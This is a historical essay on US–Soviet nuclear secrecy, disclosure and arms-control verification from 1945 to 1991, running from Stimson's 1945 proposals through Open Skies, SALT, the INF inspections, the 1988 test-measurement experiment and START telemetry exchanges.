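The first test succeeded on 16 July, as Truman, Churchill and Stalin gathered at Potsdam. There Stimson saw Soviet rule first-hand and began to doubt that control could work. In *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson)*, which he gave to Truman on 21 July, he wrote that no world organisation could control atomic energy effectively if one of its leading members was a secret-police state. He advised Truman to go slowly with any disclosure.

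On 24 July, after a meeting, Truman walked over to Stalin without his own interpreter. The State Department's *Editor's Note* says that no official record of their exchange has been found. By Truman's account, he casually mentioned a new weapon "of unusual destructive force", and Stalin said he was glad to hear it and hoped the Americans would make good use of it against the Japanese. Truman did not say that the weapon was atomic or mention future talks. According to Oppenheimer, American leaders made the disclosure to protect themselves from the worst accusations of secrecy and double-dealing.

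Stalin had known about the project for years from his spies, though Churchill, watching from a few yards away, was sure that he had no idea what he was hearing. At most, Stalin learned from Truman's remark that the weapon was now ready to use. He also saw that, two weeks before Hiroshima, his allies still would not tell him what it was. The remark therefore did little to build trust, and may have reduced it.

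### Stimson proposes a halt

Once he was home, Stimson changed his mind again. He still thought the Soviet system made agreement harder, but now believed the Americans could not use the bomb to change it. In *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (1945), dated 11 September, he proposed approaching Moscow directly after consulting Britain. The United States would stop making and improving atomic bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to do the same. It would also impound its existing bombs if all three governments promised never to use one unless all consented. They might also share future commercial and humanitarian uses of atomic energy.

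Stimson accepted that the offer meant gambling on Soviet good faith and that it might help Moscow get a bomb a little sooner. He cared less about whether the Soviets took four years or twenty to build one than about whether they would then be cooperative. He thought that if the Americans negotiated with the bomb "rather ostentatiously on our hip", the Soviets would become more suspicious and work harder to build their own. He believed that "the only way you can make a man trustworthy is to trust him". He also insisted that the offer come from Washington, because he thought the Soviets would not take an offer from an international conference seriously.

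The cabinet discussed the idea on 21 September, Stimson's last day in office. The Truman Library's *Cabinet Meeting, Friday, September 21, 1945* (1945) records him as saying that the country had no secret to give away, because "the secret will give itself away". Dean Acheson, the under-secretary of state, agreed with him, but Fred Vinson, the treasury secretary, did not. The navy secretary, James Forrestal, called the bomb "the property of the American people", which the government could not give away without their approval. The Department of Energy's *Search for a Policy on International Control* notes that most of the discussion was about sharing information on the bomb, although the core of Stimson's plan was the direct approach to Moscow.

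Stimson's successor, Robert Patterson, tried to correct this misunderstanding in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman*. Stimson had proposed a mutual halt and offered to share only knowledge about peaceful uses, not how to make atomic bombs. The misunderstanding was still politically damaging. In polls that month, about 70% of the public and over 90% of the congressmen questioned opposed sharing atomic secrets with other countries.

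Stimson's July paper contains a stronger objection than anything Forrestal said. An autocrat's policy can end with his life, so a promise from Stalin might not bind his successor. A secret-police state can also hide its actions from outsiders and from its own citizens. Stimson's September plan did not address this because it included no inspection. Congress and the press would probably have noticed if the United States had secretly restarted its bomb factories, whereas nobody in the Soviet Union could have raised the alarm. A Soviet government that cheated could have used the halt to catch up. Stimson answered that an arms race in an atmosphere of hatred was more dangerous. He may have been right, but this does not show that the Soviets would have kept the agreement.

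Moscow would have had its own reasons for doubt. It would have stopped work before it had a single bomb, with only Washington's word for protection, while the Americans kept the know-how, the factories and a small stock of finished weapons on American soil.

Truman told Stimson that he agreed with him, but then took a different course. On 3 October he asked Congress to support international arrangements for renouncing the bomb, but named only Britain and Canada as partners for the first talks. Five days later he told reporters that the United States would not share the engineering details with anyone. Byrnes, meanwhile, had tried his own approach at a foreign ministers' conference in London and failed. Molotov asked him whether he had an atomic bomb in his side pocket, and conceded little. Byrnes came home wanting neither to use the bomb as a threat nor to negotiate about it.

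### Release the knowledge first, or ban the weapon first

A week before Truman met the British and Canadian prime ministers in November 1945, Byrnes asked Bush for a policy. Bush proposed three stages. All countries would first open their research laboratories to foreign scientists. If that went well, they would exchange practical knowledge, for example about industrial uses, and set up inspections. Finally, they would agree to use atomic energy only for peaceful purposes. Byrnes asked what the United States would do with its bombs in the meantime. Bush and Groves answered that it would keep making bomb material for now. When the negotiations had advanced far enough, the president could announce a halt to bomb production, and inspectors could later check that the material had stayed in storage.

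The three leaders adopted the substance of this plan and proposed a United Nations commission to work out the details. In December Byrnes took the idea to Moscow, rather afraid that the Soviets would ask him how to make a bomb. They did not, and they agreed to the commission. Bush's plan was a version of Schelling's small instalments, but its stages carried unequal risks. Opening research laboratories would involve little risk for either side, while the abolition of American bombs, which mattered most to the Soviets, came at the end.

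A committee under Acheson and a panel under David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, then turned the idea into a plan. Their *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) argued against relying on a ban enforced by inspectors. If states ran their own atomic plants and merely promised not to make weapons, inspectors would always know less about the plants than the people they were trying to catch. The report recommended that an international agency own or manage the uranium mines and the dangerous plants, leaving only safe activities to states. Any state that ran its own mine or enrichment plant would then be breaking the rules, so inspectors would not have to work out its intentions. The United States would hand over its knowledge in stages as the agency took up its work.

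Bohr thought the report put too little emphasis on openness. American military officers, however, worried that if inspectors could go everywhere they needed to, there could be no secret military installations.

Bernard Baruch, whom Truman had chosen for the task, presented the American plan to the UN commission on 14 June 1946. Baruch kept most of the report but added that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules. Five days later Andrei Gromyko answered for the Soviet Union with a draft treaty that reversed the order of the main steps.

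| | Baruch plan | Gromyko plan |
|---|---|---|
| First step | States accept an international authority that controls mines and dangerous plants and can inspect | States ban the production, possession and use of atomic weapons |
| Existing bombs | The United States disposes of them once controls and punishments are working | States destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Knowledge | The United States releases it to the authority in stages | States exchange scientific information through a committee |
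| Cheating | International inspectors look for it, and no state can veto punishment | Each state punishes it under its own laws, other controls come later, and the veto stays |

Under the sequence Baruch proposed, Moscow would have had to give up its own bomb programme and let foreign inspectors travel through the country while the Americans still had bombs. The inspectors would have learned where Soviet industry and military bases were, and therefore what to bomb. Washington could then have declared that controls were not yet good enough and kept its weapons, and Moscow could not have taken back the information. Kimball goes further and says that the plan would have left the United States as the only country able to make an atomic bomb.

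Under Gromyko's plan, the Americans would have destroyed their bombs before anyone could check what the Soviets were doing. If the Soviets had secretly kept working on a bomb, they could have ended up with the only atomic bombs in the world. In 1947 Moscow offered periodic inspections of atomic plants, but these would have done little to find undeclared plants. Destroying the American bombs would not have made Moscow entirely safe either, because the Americans would still have known how to build more.

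Smaller steps would have helped in the early stages of disarmament but not in the last one. In mid-1946 the United States had about nine atomic bombs and no other country had any. With so few bombs in existence, a few hidden ones could decide a war, so the last stage was far riskier than the earlier ones, no matter how many steps the negotiators divided it into.

Espionage made the bargain even worse for the Soviets. Washington was offering atomic knowledge if they opened their country, but Fuchs had already given Moscow much of what it needed. American negotiators did not know this at the time and probably overestimated the value of their offer.

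Both governments also kept working on nuclear weapons. Stalin had made his bomb programme an emergency priority in August 1945, and the Americans tested two bombs in the Pacific in July 1946, during the talks. This doesn't prove that either offer was insincere, since a government that expects talks to fail will prepare for failure. In December 1946 the commission voted 10 to 0 for the American approach, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and no plan could work without Soviet participation.

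### Would earlier candour have prevented the arms race?

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Bush and Conant had guessed that the Soviets would need three or four years, and Groves twenty. Bohr and Stimson were therefore right that the secret would not last. Espionage brought the date forward, probably by a year or two, because Soviet designers largely copied the American plutonium bomb from information Fuchs had supplied. Soviet scientists could have built a bomb without that information, so perfect secrecy would only have delayed the test.

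It is much less clear that candour would have stopped the race. In 1944 Stalin already knew that the project existed. He had begun a small atomic programme of his own, using stolen information, and had not told his allies about it either. The bombing of Hiroshima turned this into an emergency programme by showing that the weapon worked and what it could do. An earlier conversation could not have made the bomb less powerful, or less attractive to a government that had just survived an invasion.

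Stalin's behaviour in 1949 doesn't suggest that he would have reciprocated disclosure. Moscow did not announce its first atomic test. American aircraft detected the radioactive debris, and Truman announced the explosion in September. The Soviet news agency replied that there had been large-scale blasting for construction work, and that the Soviet Union had possessed the secret of the atomic bomb since 1947. Even Oppenheimer, who admired Bohr's idea, knew of nothing in Stalin's conduct that gave "any shred of hope".

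The Americans would have lost little by telling Stalin about the bomb project, as Bohr proposed, because the Soviets already knew about it and the Americans would not have had to share any know-how. They might have avoided confirming Stalin's belief that his allies were conspiring against him, and they would have learned something from his answer. The main drawback, which Churchill foresaw, was that Stalin would ask for more and the Americans would have to refuse him at a time when they wanted Soviet help against Japan. That awkwardness seems worth risking for a small chance of avoiding an arms race, but the chance was probably very small. By September 1945 it was smaller still, because the Americans had used the bomb and Stimson's plan required Moscow to stop work rather than just talk.

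By 1948, Bohr wanted more than early consultation. In a memorandum to the American secretary of state that year, he suggested that the United States offer complete openness to any country that would reciprocate, so that each could see the others' actual situation. He made the idea public in his letter to the United Nations in June 1950. By then the Soviets had the atomic bomb, and Truman had decided to develop the much more powerful hydrogen bomb.

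### Open Skies

Five years later, President Dwight Eisenhower made an offer that resembled part of Bohr's. At a summit in Geneva on 21 July 1955, he proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange complete blueprints of their military establishments and let each other photograph their territory from the air. Each side could then see whether the other was preparing a surprise attack. The proposal, which became known as Open Skies, required neither country to disarm or share know-how. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet party leader, told Eisenhower the same day that it was a plan for espionage.

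Open Skies offered both countries the same terms, but the United States would have learned far more from it because the Soviet Union was more secretive. Soviet officials could already learn a great deal about the United States from newspapers, published maps and congressional hearings. Americans knew so little about the Soviet interior that their air force was unsure where many of its targets were.

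Invented numbers can show how much this matters. Suppose that a complete picture of a country's forces is worth 100 to its rival, and that revealing it harms that country by 60. Suppose also that 80% of the American picture is already public, but only 10% of the Soviet one.

| | Gains from the other's disclosure | Loses by its own disclosure | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 90 | 12 | +78 |
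| Soviet Union | 20 | 54 | −34 |

Moscow would be right to refuse this exchange even if it fully trusted the Americans to carry out their side. On these figures, Washington could still have won its agreement by adding a concession worth more than 34 and less than 78, such as limits on its bombers or overseas bases. The Soviets did complain that the offer left out American forces in other countries and did not reduce anyone's weapons. But the Americans would have gained, among other things, a list of targets, which probably hurts its owner about as much as it helps the enemy. If revealing the Soviet picture harmed Moscow by 100 instead of 60, its loss would rise to 90 and its net result would fall to −70. The concession would then have to be worth more than 70, leaving Washington with almost no gain.

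Moscow also had weaknesses to hide. It had far fewer bombers and nuclear weapons than the United States, and it exaggerated the size of its M-4 bomber fleet at an air show in the same month as the summit. American photographs taken under Open Skies would soon have exposed the bluff. That might have slowed the American bomber programme, but it would also have shown the Americans how few Soviet bombers could strike back if they attacked first. A weak state that believes secrecy protects it may therefore refuse disclosure, even if its rival builds more weapons out of fear.

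In May 1955 the Soviets had made their own proposal, to station foreign observers at ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields to watch for large troop movements. These posts could have given warning of an invasion without revealing much about the rest of the country. Each government seems to have favoured the form of inspection that required it to give up less. In October Eisenhower offered to accept the posts if the Soviets accepted the flights, but they would not.

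Some American officials had expected a refusal and saw the offer partly as propaganda. The United States was also already building the U-2, a spy plane that could take the photographs while flying too high for Soviet fighters to reach. The U-2 began crossing the Soviet Union in July 1956, and from 1960 satellites could photograph the country without Soviet consent. The United States then had much less reason to disclose its own secrets in exchange for permission to photograph Soviet territory.

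## From safety devices to missile data, 1962–1991

In 1962 the United States began fitting locks to its nuclear weapons and said so publicly, without asking the Soviet Union for anything in return. In 1991 the two governments agreed to send each other recordings of their missile tests, along with the machines to play them. Most of the move toward reciprocal disclosure came after 1985, although satellites had made some of it possible much earlier.

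### Locks on warheads

A permissive action link is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters a code held by a higher authority. The earliest were mechanical combination locks. President Kennedy wanted them because the United States had placed nuclear weapons with NATO forces in Europe, and he feared that an ally might seize one or a deranged soldier might try to fire one. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified government records, notes that Kennedy stopped sending weapons to Europe until plans for the locks were under way. On 6 June 1962, in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No 160* (1962), he ordered locks for every weapon in NATO commands or on its way there, whether American or allied troops held it.

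The order was secret, but in December John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, discussed the locks in a public speech in Michigan. Anyone in Moscow who read the speech could learn that the locks existed and what they were for, though not how to build one.

Revealing this much about the safety device did the United States very little harm, because it didn't help Soviet forces find a missile base or shoot down a bomber. If the Soviets copied the idea, Americans would be safer too. A state that discloses a safety device may therefore gain even if its rival discloses nothing in return, so it has no reason to wait for an exchange.

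Some details would have been more dangerous to disclose. A thief who knew the design might find a way round the lock on a stolen weapon. A rival that knew where the codes were held would know which headquarters to destroy to make the weapons useless. American officers also objected to the locks themselves, because they feared that the locks would fail in a crisis and reduce their independence.

The evidence that Moscow acted on the disclosure is thin. The Soviet warheads in Cuba in October 1962 had no such locks, and Soviet forces later fitted coded locks to many of their weapons. That sequence is consistent with copying. But Soviet leaders had always controlled their armed forces tightly, and for years they stored warheads apart from the troops who would fire them, so they may have wanted locks anyway. Settling the question would require Soviet records from the 1960s that discuss the American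 devices.

In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement to reduce the risk of nuclear war. A Soviet delegate later told the American broadcaster WGBH that it covered measures against accidental and unauthorised launches. Each side promised to maintain and improve its own safeguards as it thought necessary, so neither had to disclose them to the other.

### Counting launchers from space

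Weapons themselves were much harder to discuss. In 1964 the United States proposed that both countries freeze their numbers of missiles, bombers and missile defences, with inspectors on each other's territory. The Soviets refused the inspectors. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, by Coe and Vaynman, shows from American records that officials in Washington didn't want inspections either. They feared that inspections would reveal the characteristics of American warheads and of the devices that helped them get past defences. But they also thought that without inspections they could not tell whether the Soviets were complying.

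Coe and Vaynman call this problem the transparency–security trade-off. The information that proves a state is keeping an agreement may also help its rival in a war. In 1964 the trade-off was severe enough to rule out any deal.

Satellites let the United States observe Soviet missile sites without Soviet consent. By the late 1960s they could reliably photograph missile silos, which take a long time to build and can't move. The photographs could not show whether a silo held a missile or how many missiles were in storage. When the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in Helsinki in November 1969, the negotiators therefore shifted from limiting missiles, as the earlier proposed freeze would have done, to limiting silos and submarine launchers. In the agreements of 1972, each side also promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide what those satellites were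 used to monitor.

The Soviet delegate who spoke to WGBH remembered both delegations being unusually candid about their security. But the Soviets seem not to have disclosed numbers. The Americans supplied the figures for both sides' forces, and the negotiators used Western names for Soviet missiles. By a well-known account, General Nikolai Ogarkov took an American officer aside and asked him not to discuss Soviet weapons in front of the Soviet civilians, who were not supposed to know about them.

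The 1972 agreement on offensive weapons froze silo construction but gave no total for land-based missile launchers. American officials estimated that the Soviet Union had 1,618, compared with 1,054 for the United States, but Moscow could accept the freeze without confirming the Soviet figure.

Whenever the Americans gave a figure for Soviet forces under this arrangement, Soviet officers could compare it with the true one and judge how well American intelligence worked. Washington presumably accepted this drawback because the Soviets already knew roughly what a satellite could see.

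### The agreed figures of 1979

In the second round of talks, SALT II, the Americans pressed the Soviets to supply their own figures. When the Soviet delegation finally did, its leader, Vladimir Semyonov, reportedly told his American counterpart that they had just repealed 400 years of Russian history. President Carter and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the treaty on 18 June 1979, with a memorandum listing each side's forces on that day.

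| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers of intercontinental missiles | 1,054 | 1,398 |
| Of these, for missiles with several warheads | 550 | 608 |
| Launchers of submarine missiles | 656 | 950 |
| Of these, for missiles with several warheads | 496 | 144 |
| Heavy bombers | 573 | 156 |
| Total launchers and bombers | 2,283 | 2,504 |

The treaty would have lowered the limit to 2,250 at the end of 1981, so on these figures the Soviets would have had to give up 254 launchers or bombers and the Americans 33.

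According to a summary of the treaty published by the Federation of American Scientists, the United States did not need the Soviet figures to check compliance, because it could count the weapons itself. The figures helped ensure that both governments were counting the same things. *SALT II* (1979) had to define an intercontinental missile as one with a range of more than 5,500 kilometres, the shortest distance between the mainlands of the two countries. The negotiators also agreed that once a side had tested a type of missile with several warheads, every missile of that type would count as having them, because otherwise the Americans would have had to look inside individual Soviet missiles.

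The exchange also gave the Americans an easy test of Soviet honesty, since they already knew most of the answers. Correct answers proved little about weapons that satellites could not see, because a government has every reason to give the right number when it knows its rival can check. But Soviet officials had now put an official figure in writing and would have had to explain any later discrepancy.

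The two sides agreed to update the figures at each session of a joint commission. In January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote, and the treaty never entered into force. Both governments said they would respect its limits for the time being, but regular updates began only under a later treaty.

### Reagan's offer to share missile defences

Nazarkin (2021), a former Soviet negotiator, counts the early 1980s among the worst periods of the Cold War. In March 1983 President Reagan announced a research programme, later called the Strategic Defense Initiative, to defend the United States against ballistic missiles. Moscow feared that the Americans would one day be able to strike first and shoot down whatever missiles the Soviets had left to fire back. Reagan replied that the United States would share the technology.

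Reagan repeated his offer to share missile defences when he met the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, at Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986. Under the American proposal, both countries would get rid of their ballistic missiles over ten years and could then deploy defences. Gorbachev said he could not take the promise to share seriously, because the Americans would not even share oil-drilling equipment, machine tools or milking machines. He added that giving away missile defences would be a second American revolution. Reagan replied that he would not have wanted the programme if he had thought its benefits could not be shared.

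Reagan may well have been sincere, but that did little to help because his term would end in January 1989 and a successor would have to carry out the promise. If two later administrations each had a 70% chance of honouring it, Moscow would have had about an even chance of getting the technology after giving up existing missiles. Congress and the Pentagon would also have had good reasons to object to giving the technology away.

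Washington had recently gone back on an offer of earthquake sensors, which supported Gorbachev's doubt that it would hand over its most advanced weapons. In 1979, during talks on banning nuclear tests, the American delegation proposed an American seismic station at Obninsk, near Moscow. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that the Soviets accepted a few months later. By then Washington had tightened its technology export controls because of Afghanistan, and it decided it could not supply the equipment.

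The usual remedy for such distrust is to share a little first, but in 1986 there was hardly anything to share because the defences did not exist. Reagan was offering to share know-how later in return for weapons cuts now. The meeting broke down mainly because Gorbachev demanded that the Americans confine their research to the laboratory for ten years, so more convincing promises to share might not have saved it. In February 1987 Gorbachev agreed to negotiate on intermediate-range missiles separately, which kept the dispute over missile defence out of the resulting treaty.

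### The data and inspections of 1987

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987. It banned all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The most important Soviet missile it covered was the SS-20. Crews could move its mobile launchers at night to avoid satellites, so the satellite monitoring that had worked for silos would not work for the SS-20. *Nuclear Arms Reduction*, from the Moscow-based Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies, describes the treaty as the first to include a full and detailed exchange of data.

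Each side declared how many banned missiles and launchers it had and where they were, including those in storage. A memorandum gave the coordinates of each base, depot and factory and listed what was there on 1 November 1987. The two governments also exchanged site diagrams, photographs, and the dimensions and weights of each type of missile, so that inspectors could recognise them. They then had to update the data every six months and notify each other when they moved missiles between sites.

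Giving a rival the coordinates of missile bases was less reckless here than it would normally be, because each side had promised to remove the missiles within three years. The coordinates therefore lost much of their value as a list of targets. Both sides still ran some risk in the meantime, and some of the sites had other military uses.

The treaty provided for several kinds of inspection, each of which covered a different way of cheating.

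| Inspection | When | What it checked |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Within 90 days of the treaty taking effect | That the declared sites held what the memorandum listed |
| Elimination | Until June 1991 | That the missiles and launchers were really destroyed |
| Close-out | After a site had given up its banned weapons | That the work there had stopped |
| Short-notice | Up to 20 a year at first, then fewer | That no banned missiles had come back |
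| Factory gate | Continuously, at one plant in each country | That no new ones were leaving |

For a short-notice inspection, the inspectors named the site only after they had arrived in the country, and the host had to get them there within nine hours. If a government kept missiles at one of 100 declared sites and inspectors chose 20 at random each year, they would have about a 49% chance of visiting that site within three years. Inspectors had no right to visit undeclared sites, so each government still depended on satellites and spies for those.

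American negotiators had originally wanted much more. In the first round of talks, which ended in 1983, they proposed inspections at any time and any place connected with missiles. Critics called this the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let the Soviets inspect a breakfast-cereal plant. As a deal became more likely, officials began to consider what Soviet inspectors might learn in American factories about stealth aircraft, radar or production methods. The CIA even suggested dropping on-site inspection altogether. Washington seems to have found broad inspections easier to support while it expected Moscow to refuse them.

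The Soviet factory at Votkinsk posed a particular problem because it had made the banned SS-20 and was still making the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty allowed. The two missiles had the same first stage and looked much alike inside their canisters. Inspectors who opened every canister would learn a great deal about a missile the Soviets intended to keep, but if they opened none, the Soviets could go on building SS-20s and ship them as SS-25s.

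Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, had been developing ways to monitor factory gates since late 1983 and had built a full-scale demonstration site. The solution for Votkinsk was a kind of X-ray scanner. The two missiles had second stages of different sizes, so the Americans could confirm that a missile was not an SS-20 by measuring only that stage through the closed canister, without seeing the rest of the missile. Soviet inspectors watched the gate of a missile plant in Utah in return.

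Soviet officials still worried about secrecy with the scanner in place, and they later complained that its images were several centimetres larger than agreed. The precision of the complaint suggests that the Soviet side had worked out how much each extra centimetre might reveal.

By the 1991 deadline, the Soviets had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the Americans 846, but these totals don't show that the declarations were complete. In 1990 it emerged that before signing, Moscow had given dozens of SS-23s, a banned type, to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria and had not mentioned them. Moscow argued that the missiles were no longer Soviet. Still, a total ban made hidden missiles less useful, because crews could not openly train with or test them, and a single confirmed sighting of a Soviet one would have proved a violation.

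### Measuring each other's nuclear tests

The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 addressed a dispute over whether anyone could measure a Soviet nuclear test accurately enough to know if it complied with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. In that treaty, signed in July 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union had limited their underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Both said they were observing the limit, although the US Senate had not approved the treaty.

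The Americans estimated Soviet yields from earthquake-like waves that reached seismic stations abroad. They first worked out the magnitude of the explosion from the size of the waves, then converted it to a yield with a formula of the form

magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + correction for the site.

They derived A and B from explosions of known yield, mostly their own tests in Nevada. The hot rock deep under Nevada weakens seismic waves much more than the rock under the Soviet sites does, so without a correction, a Soviet test would look bigger than it was. The Americans had seen how large this error could be in 1965, when they set off an 80-kiloton device in Alaska and the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons.

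Under the 1974 treaty, once both sides had ratified it, each would give the other the yields of two past tests for every geologically distinct part of its test sites. The other side could then use these yields to correct its formula. But the Americans did not ratify, so no exchange took place until June 1988. Meanwhile the US Air Force adopted a correction only about half as large as the seismic data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. From 1981 the Reagan administration repeatedly accused Moscow of "likely" violations.

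American officials also described the remaining random error as an opportunity for cheating. They put it at a factor of two, meaning 95% of estimates for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. One official told Congress that a Soviet test appearing to be 150 kilotons might really be 300. Van der Vink and Paine answer that a government planning a 300-kiloton test would have to consider its chance of getting away with it, which was less than 1 in 40.

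A smaller violation would be harder to detect. On the same assumptions, a 200-kiloton test would appear within the limit about one time in five. If the Americans could reduce the error from a factor of two to a factor of 1.3, that chance would fall to about 1 in 70. Better measurement was therefore useful even if the accusations were wrong.

The Reagan administration wanted to measure the yield of nuclear tests with a method called CORRTEX. Engineers drill a hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable and shortens it. Instruments record how fast the cable shortens over a few thousandths of a second, and scientists can calculate the yield from the speed of the shock wave and the type of rock. The administration claimed the error would be no more than a factor of 1.3 for tests above 50 kilotons in familiar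 kinds of rock.

CORRTEX requires people and equipment at the other country's test site, next to a live nuclear weapon. A cable that close can also pick up electrical signals from the explosion, which may reveal something about the bomb's design. Officials had to persuade the Soviets that the Americans would learn only the yield.

At the Washington summit in December 1987, the two governments agreed to a trial in which each would set off one nuclear device at its own test site while the other measured the explosion. The tests took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and at Semipalatinsk in Soviet Kazakhstan on 14 September. In a statement on the day of the first test, the White House said the Americans hoped to give the Soviets the information they needed to accept CORRTEX (Reagan Library, 1988). Each side could use the measurement methods it preferred, and the scientists discussed the results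 afterwards.

According to press reports cited by van der Vink and Paine, CORRTEX measured the Nevada test at 155 to 163 kilotons, which on its face put the United States over the limit. Soviet seismic stations, using the method that Washington had dismissed as unreliable, measured 140. The Soviet news agency TASS said that this was the planned yield and reported that an American device had registered an American violation. If 140 was correct, CORRTEX was off by 11 to 16%, well within the error its supporters claimed. But measurement error could also explain why many of the Soviet tests that Washington had called likely violations appeared to exceed the limit.

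The Soviets learned how CORRTEX worked and how much they would have to let the Americans see. The Americans obtained the yield of a nuclear explosion at Semipalatinsk, which they could use to correct their estimates for other tests there. Soviet officials had also supplied yields for five past tests. The US government refused to publish these figures, so they stayed secret from the American public even though Soviet officials said Moscow had no objection to their release.

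Scientists could check some of the Soviet disclosures against seismic records. In 1989 a Soviet journal published the yields of many earlier explosions. A seismic station in Norway had good measurements of a wave that travels through the earth's crust for four of them, and the yields estimated from those measurements all agreed with the published figures to within a factor of 1.3. Four explosions are a very small sample, but they suggest that seismic stations could have measured yields about as well as CORRTEX once they had reliable yields for calibration.

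van der Vink and Paine think that some American officials preferred CORRTEX for a different reason. It works only if the owner of the bomb announces the test and lets others drill next to it, so it is useless for catching secret tests under a complete ban. Time spent on CORRTEX was time not spent negotiating such a ban, and a former Pentagon official said in 1988 that some in the government saw this as an advantage. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group that wanted a ban, so he had a stake in the argument. But the official, Frank Gaffney, opposed one, which makes his account harder to dismiss.

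The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) had already shown that Moscow would accept seismic stations. *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* (Cochran, 1987) describes an agreement that Cochran negotiated with the Soviet Academy of Sciences in May 1986. Under it, private American scientists set up three stations around the test site in Kazakhstan, more than two years before the official experiment.

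The participants valued the experiment mostly for the people they met. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* quotes Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical delegation in Nevada, as saying that personal contact with American nuclear physicists mattered more than the procedures. Weapons scientists from the two countries went on to work together for years. The experiment was slow to produce results for checking the 150-kiloton limit. The two governments signed new verification rules in June 1990 and brought the treaty into force that December. The last Soviet nuclear test was on 24 October, so the Americans never had a Soviet test to measure under the new rules.

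### Tapes from missile tests

During a test flight, a missile radios measurements, known as telemetry, to its makers. The State Department's *New START Treaty and Telemetry* (2010) lists acceleration, temperature and stage separation times as examples. A rival with a ship or listening post in the right place can also record the signals and learn from them how much weight the missile can carry and how many warheads it can release.

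Acceleration is especially revealing because it can show how many warheads a missile carries. The last stage of a missile with several warheads carries them on a small powered platform, which releases them one at a time. If the platform weighs 1,000 kilograms and carries ten 100-kilogram warheads, releasing the first reduces the total from 2,000 to 1,900 kilograms, so the same thrust produces about 5% more acceleration. An analyst who sees ten such jumps knows that the missile can carry at least ten warheads.

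The SALT II treaty banned the encryption of telemetry only where it would impede verification. This left each side to decide which signals the other needed. If the Americans complained about an encrypted channel, they would reveal that they had been relying on it, and perhaps how well their listening posts worked. The Soviets could then say the channel had nothing to do with the treaty, and the Americans could not prove otherwise without reading it.

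The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which Gorbachev and President George H. W. Bush signed on 31 July 1991, reversed this. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, each side had to take measurements on board during every test of an intercontinental or submarine-launched missile, and broadcast them without encryption except in a few permitted cases. A state could no longer justify encrypting a signal by calling it irrelevant, and its rival did not have to explain which signals it wanted.

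After each flight, the testing side had to hand over a recording of everything the missile had broadcast. The deadline was 50 days, according to an official analysis published by the Federation of American Scientists, and the parties later extended it to 65. In permitted cases, a missile could store its measurements in a capsule instead of broadcasting them, and the tester had to hand over that recording too if it recovered the capsule.

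Because the recipient could not use a tape of numbers without knowing what they measured, the tester also supplied the data needed to interpret them and a profile of the missile's acceleration. Tapes recorded on one country's machines might not play on the other's, so under the State Department's *START Treaty Annex 1 to the Telemetry Protocol* each side provided the other with playback equipment of a listed make and model. The State Department's *START Treaty Annex 3 to the Telemetry Protocol* barred the recipient from publishing the other side's data. This kept the information from other countries and probably made the exchange easier for the missile designers to accept.

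A government could still alter a tape before sending it. But the rival's ships and listening posts had probably recorded part of the broadcast, and any mismatch would expose the fraud. Because the tester could not know which parts the rival had missed, even an incomplete recording could help deter the tester from altering any part of the tape.

The two sides needed this information because the treaty counted missile warheads by assigning an agreed number to each type of missile. It limited each side to 1,600 missile launchers and bombers and to 6,000 warheads "attributed" to them, according to the State Department's *START Treaty*. Test data helped to show whether the agreed number for a missile was too low. As with the SS-20, the negotiators also added data on quantity and location. A 1991 State Department summary, quoted in the Heritage Foundation's *New START*, says that the two sides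 were to exchange data on the numbers, locations and technical characteristics of their weapons before they signed.

The tapes disclosed missile performance, which is more sensitive than a count of launchers. They gave away less than they might seem to, because each side could already intercept some of the other's signals and the tapes revealed little about how to build the missile. Each side also received as many kinds of data as it gave, and neither had to wait long for the other to keep a promise. If one government withheld its tapes after a flight, the other could withhold its own after the next.

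### What Gorbachev explains

Gorbachev's leadership can't explain the early progress, which came before he took power. The Americans disclosed their warhead locks when Khrushchev was in power, and the agreements on launchers and the figures of 1979 came under Brezhnev. Satellites explain most of that progress. Moscow could no longer keep its silos secret, so it lost little by discussing them.

In the first round of talks on intermediate-range missiles, Soviet officials refused inspections because they believed the Americans would use them to find the strengths and weaknesses of Soviet weapons. By 1986 Soviet agencies had concluded that these fears were exaggerated. At a Politburo meeting that August, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, objected that inspectors in Europe would see how weak and disorganised the Soviet divisions were. The civilian leaders outvoted him,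 and the Soviet Union agreed to admit foreign inspectors.

Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, later wrote that the opposition to inspections was "basically an effort to hide our weaknesses and inadequacies". Coe and Vaynman think he meant weaknesses that would embarrass the generals rather than ones the Americans could exploit in a war. On this view, inspections even helped Gorbachev by letting him learn more about what his own military was doing. Shevardnadze was defending a policy he had championed, so his account may make the military's objections sound weaker than they were, but Akhromeyev's reported words support it.

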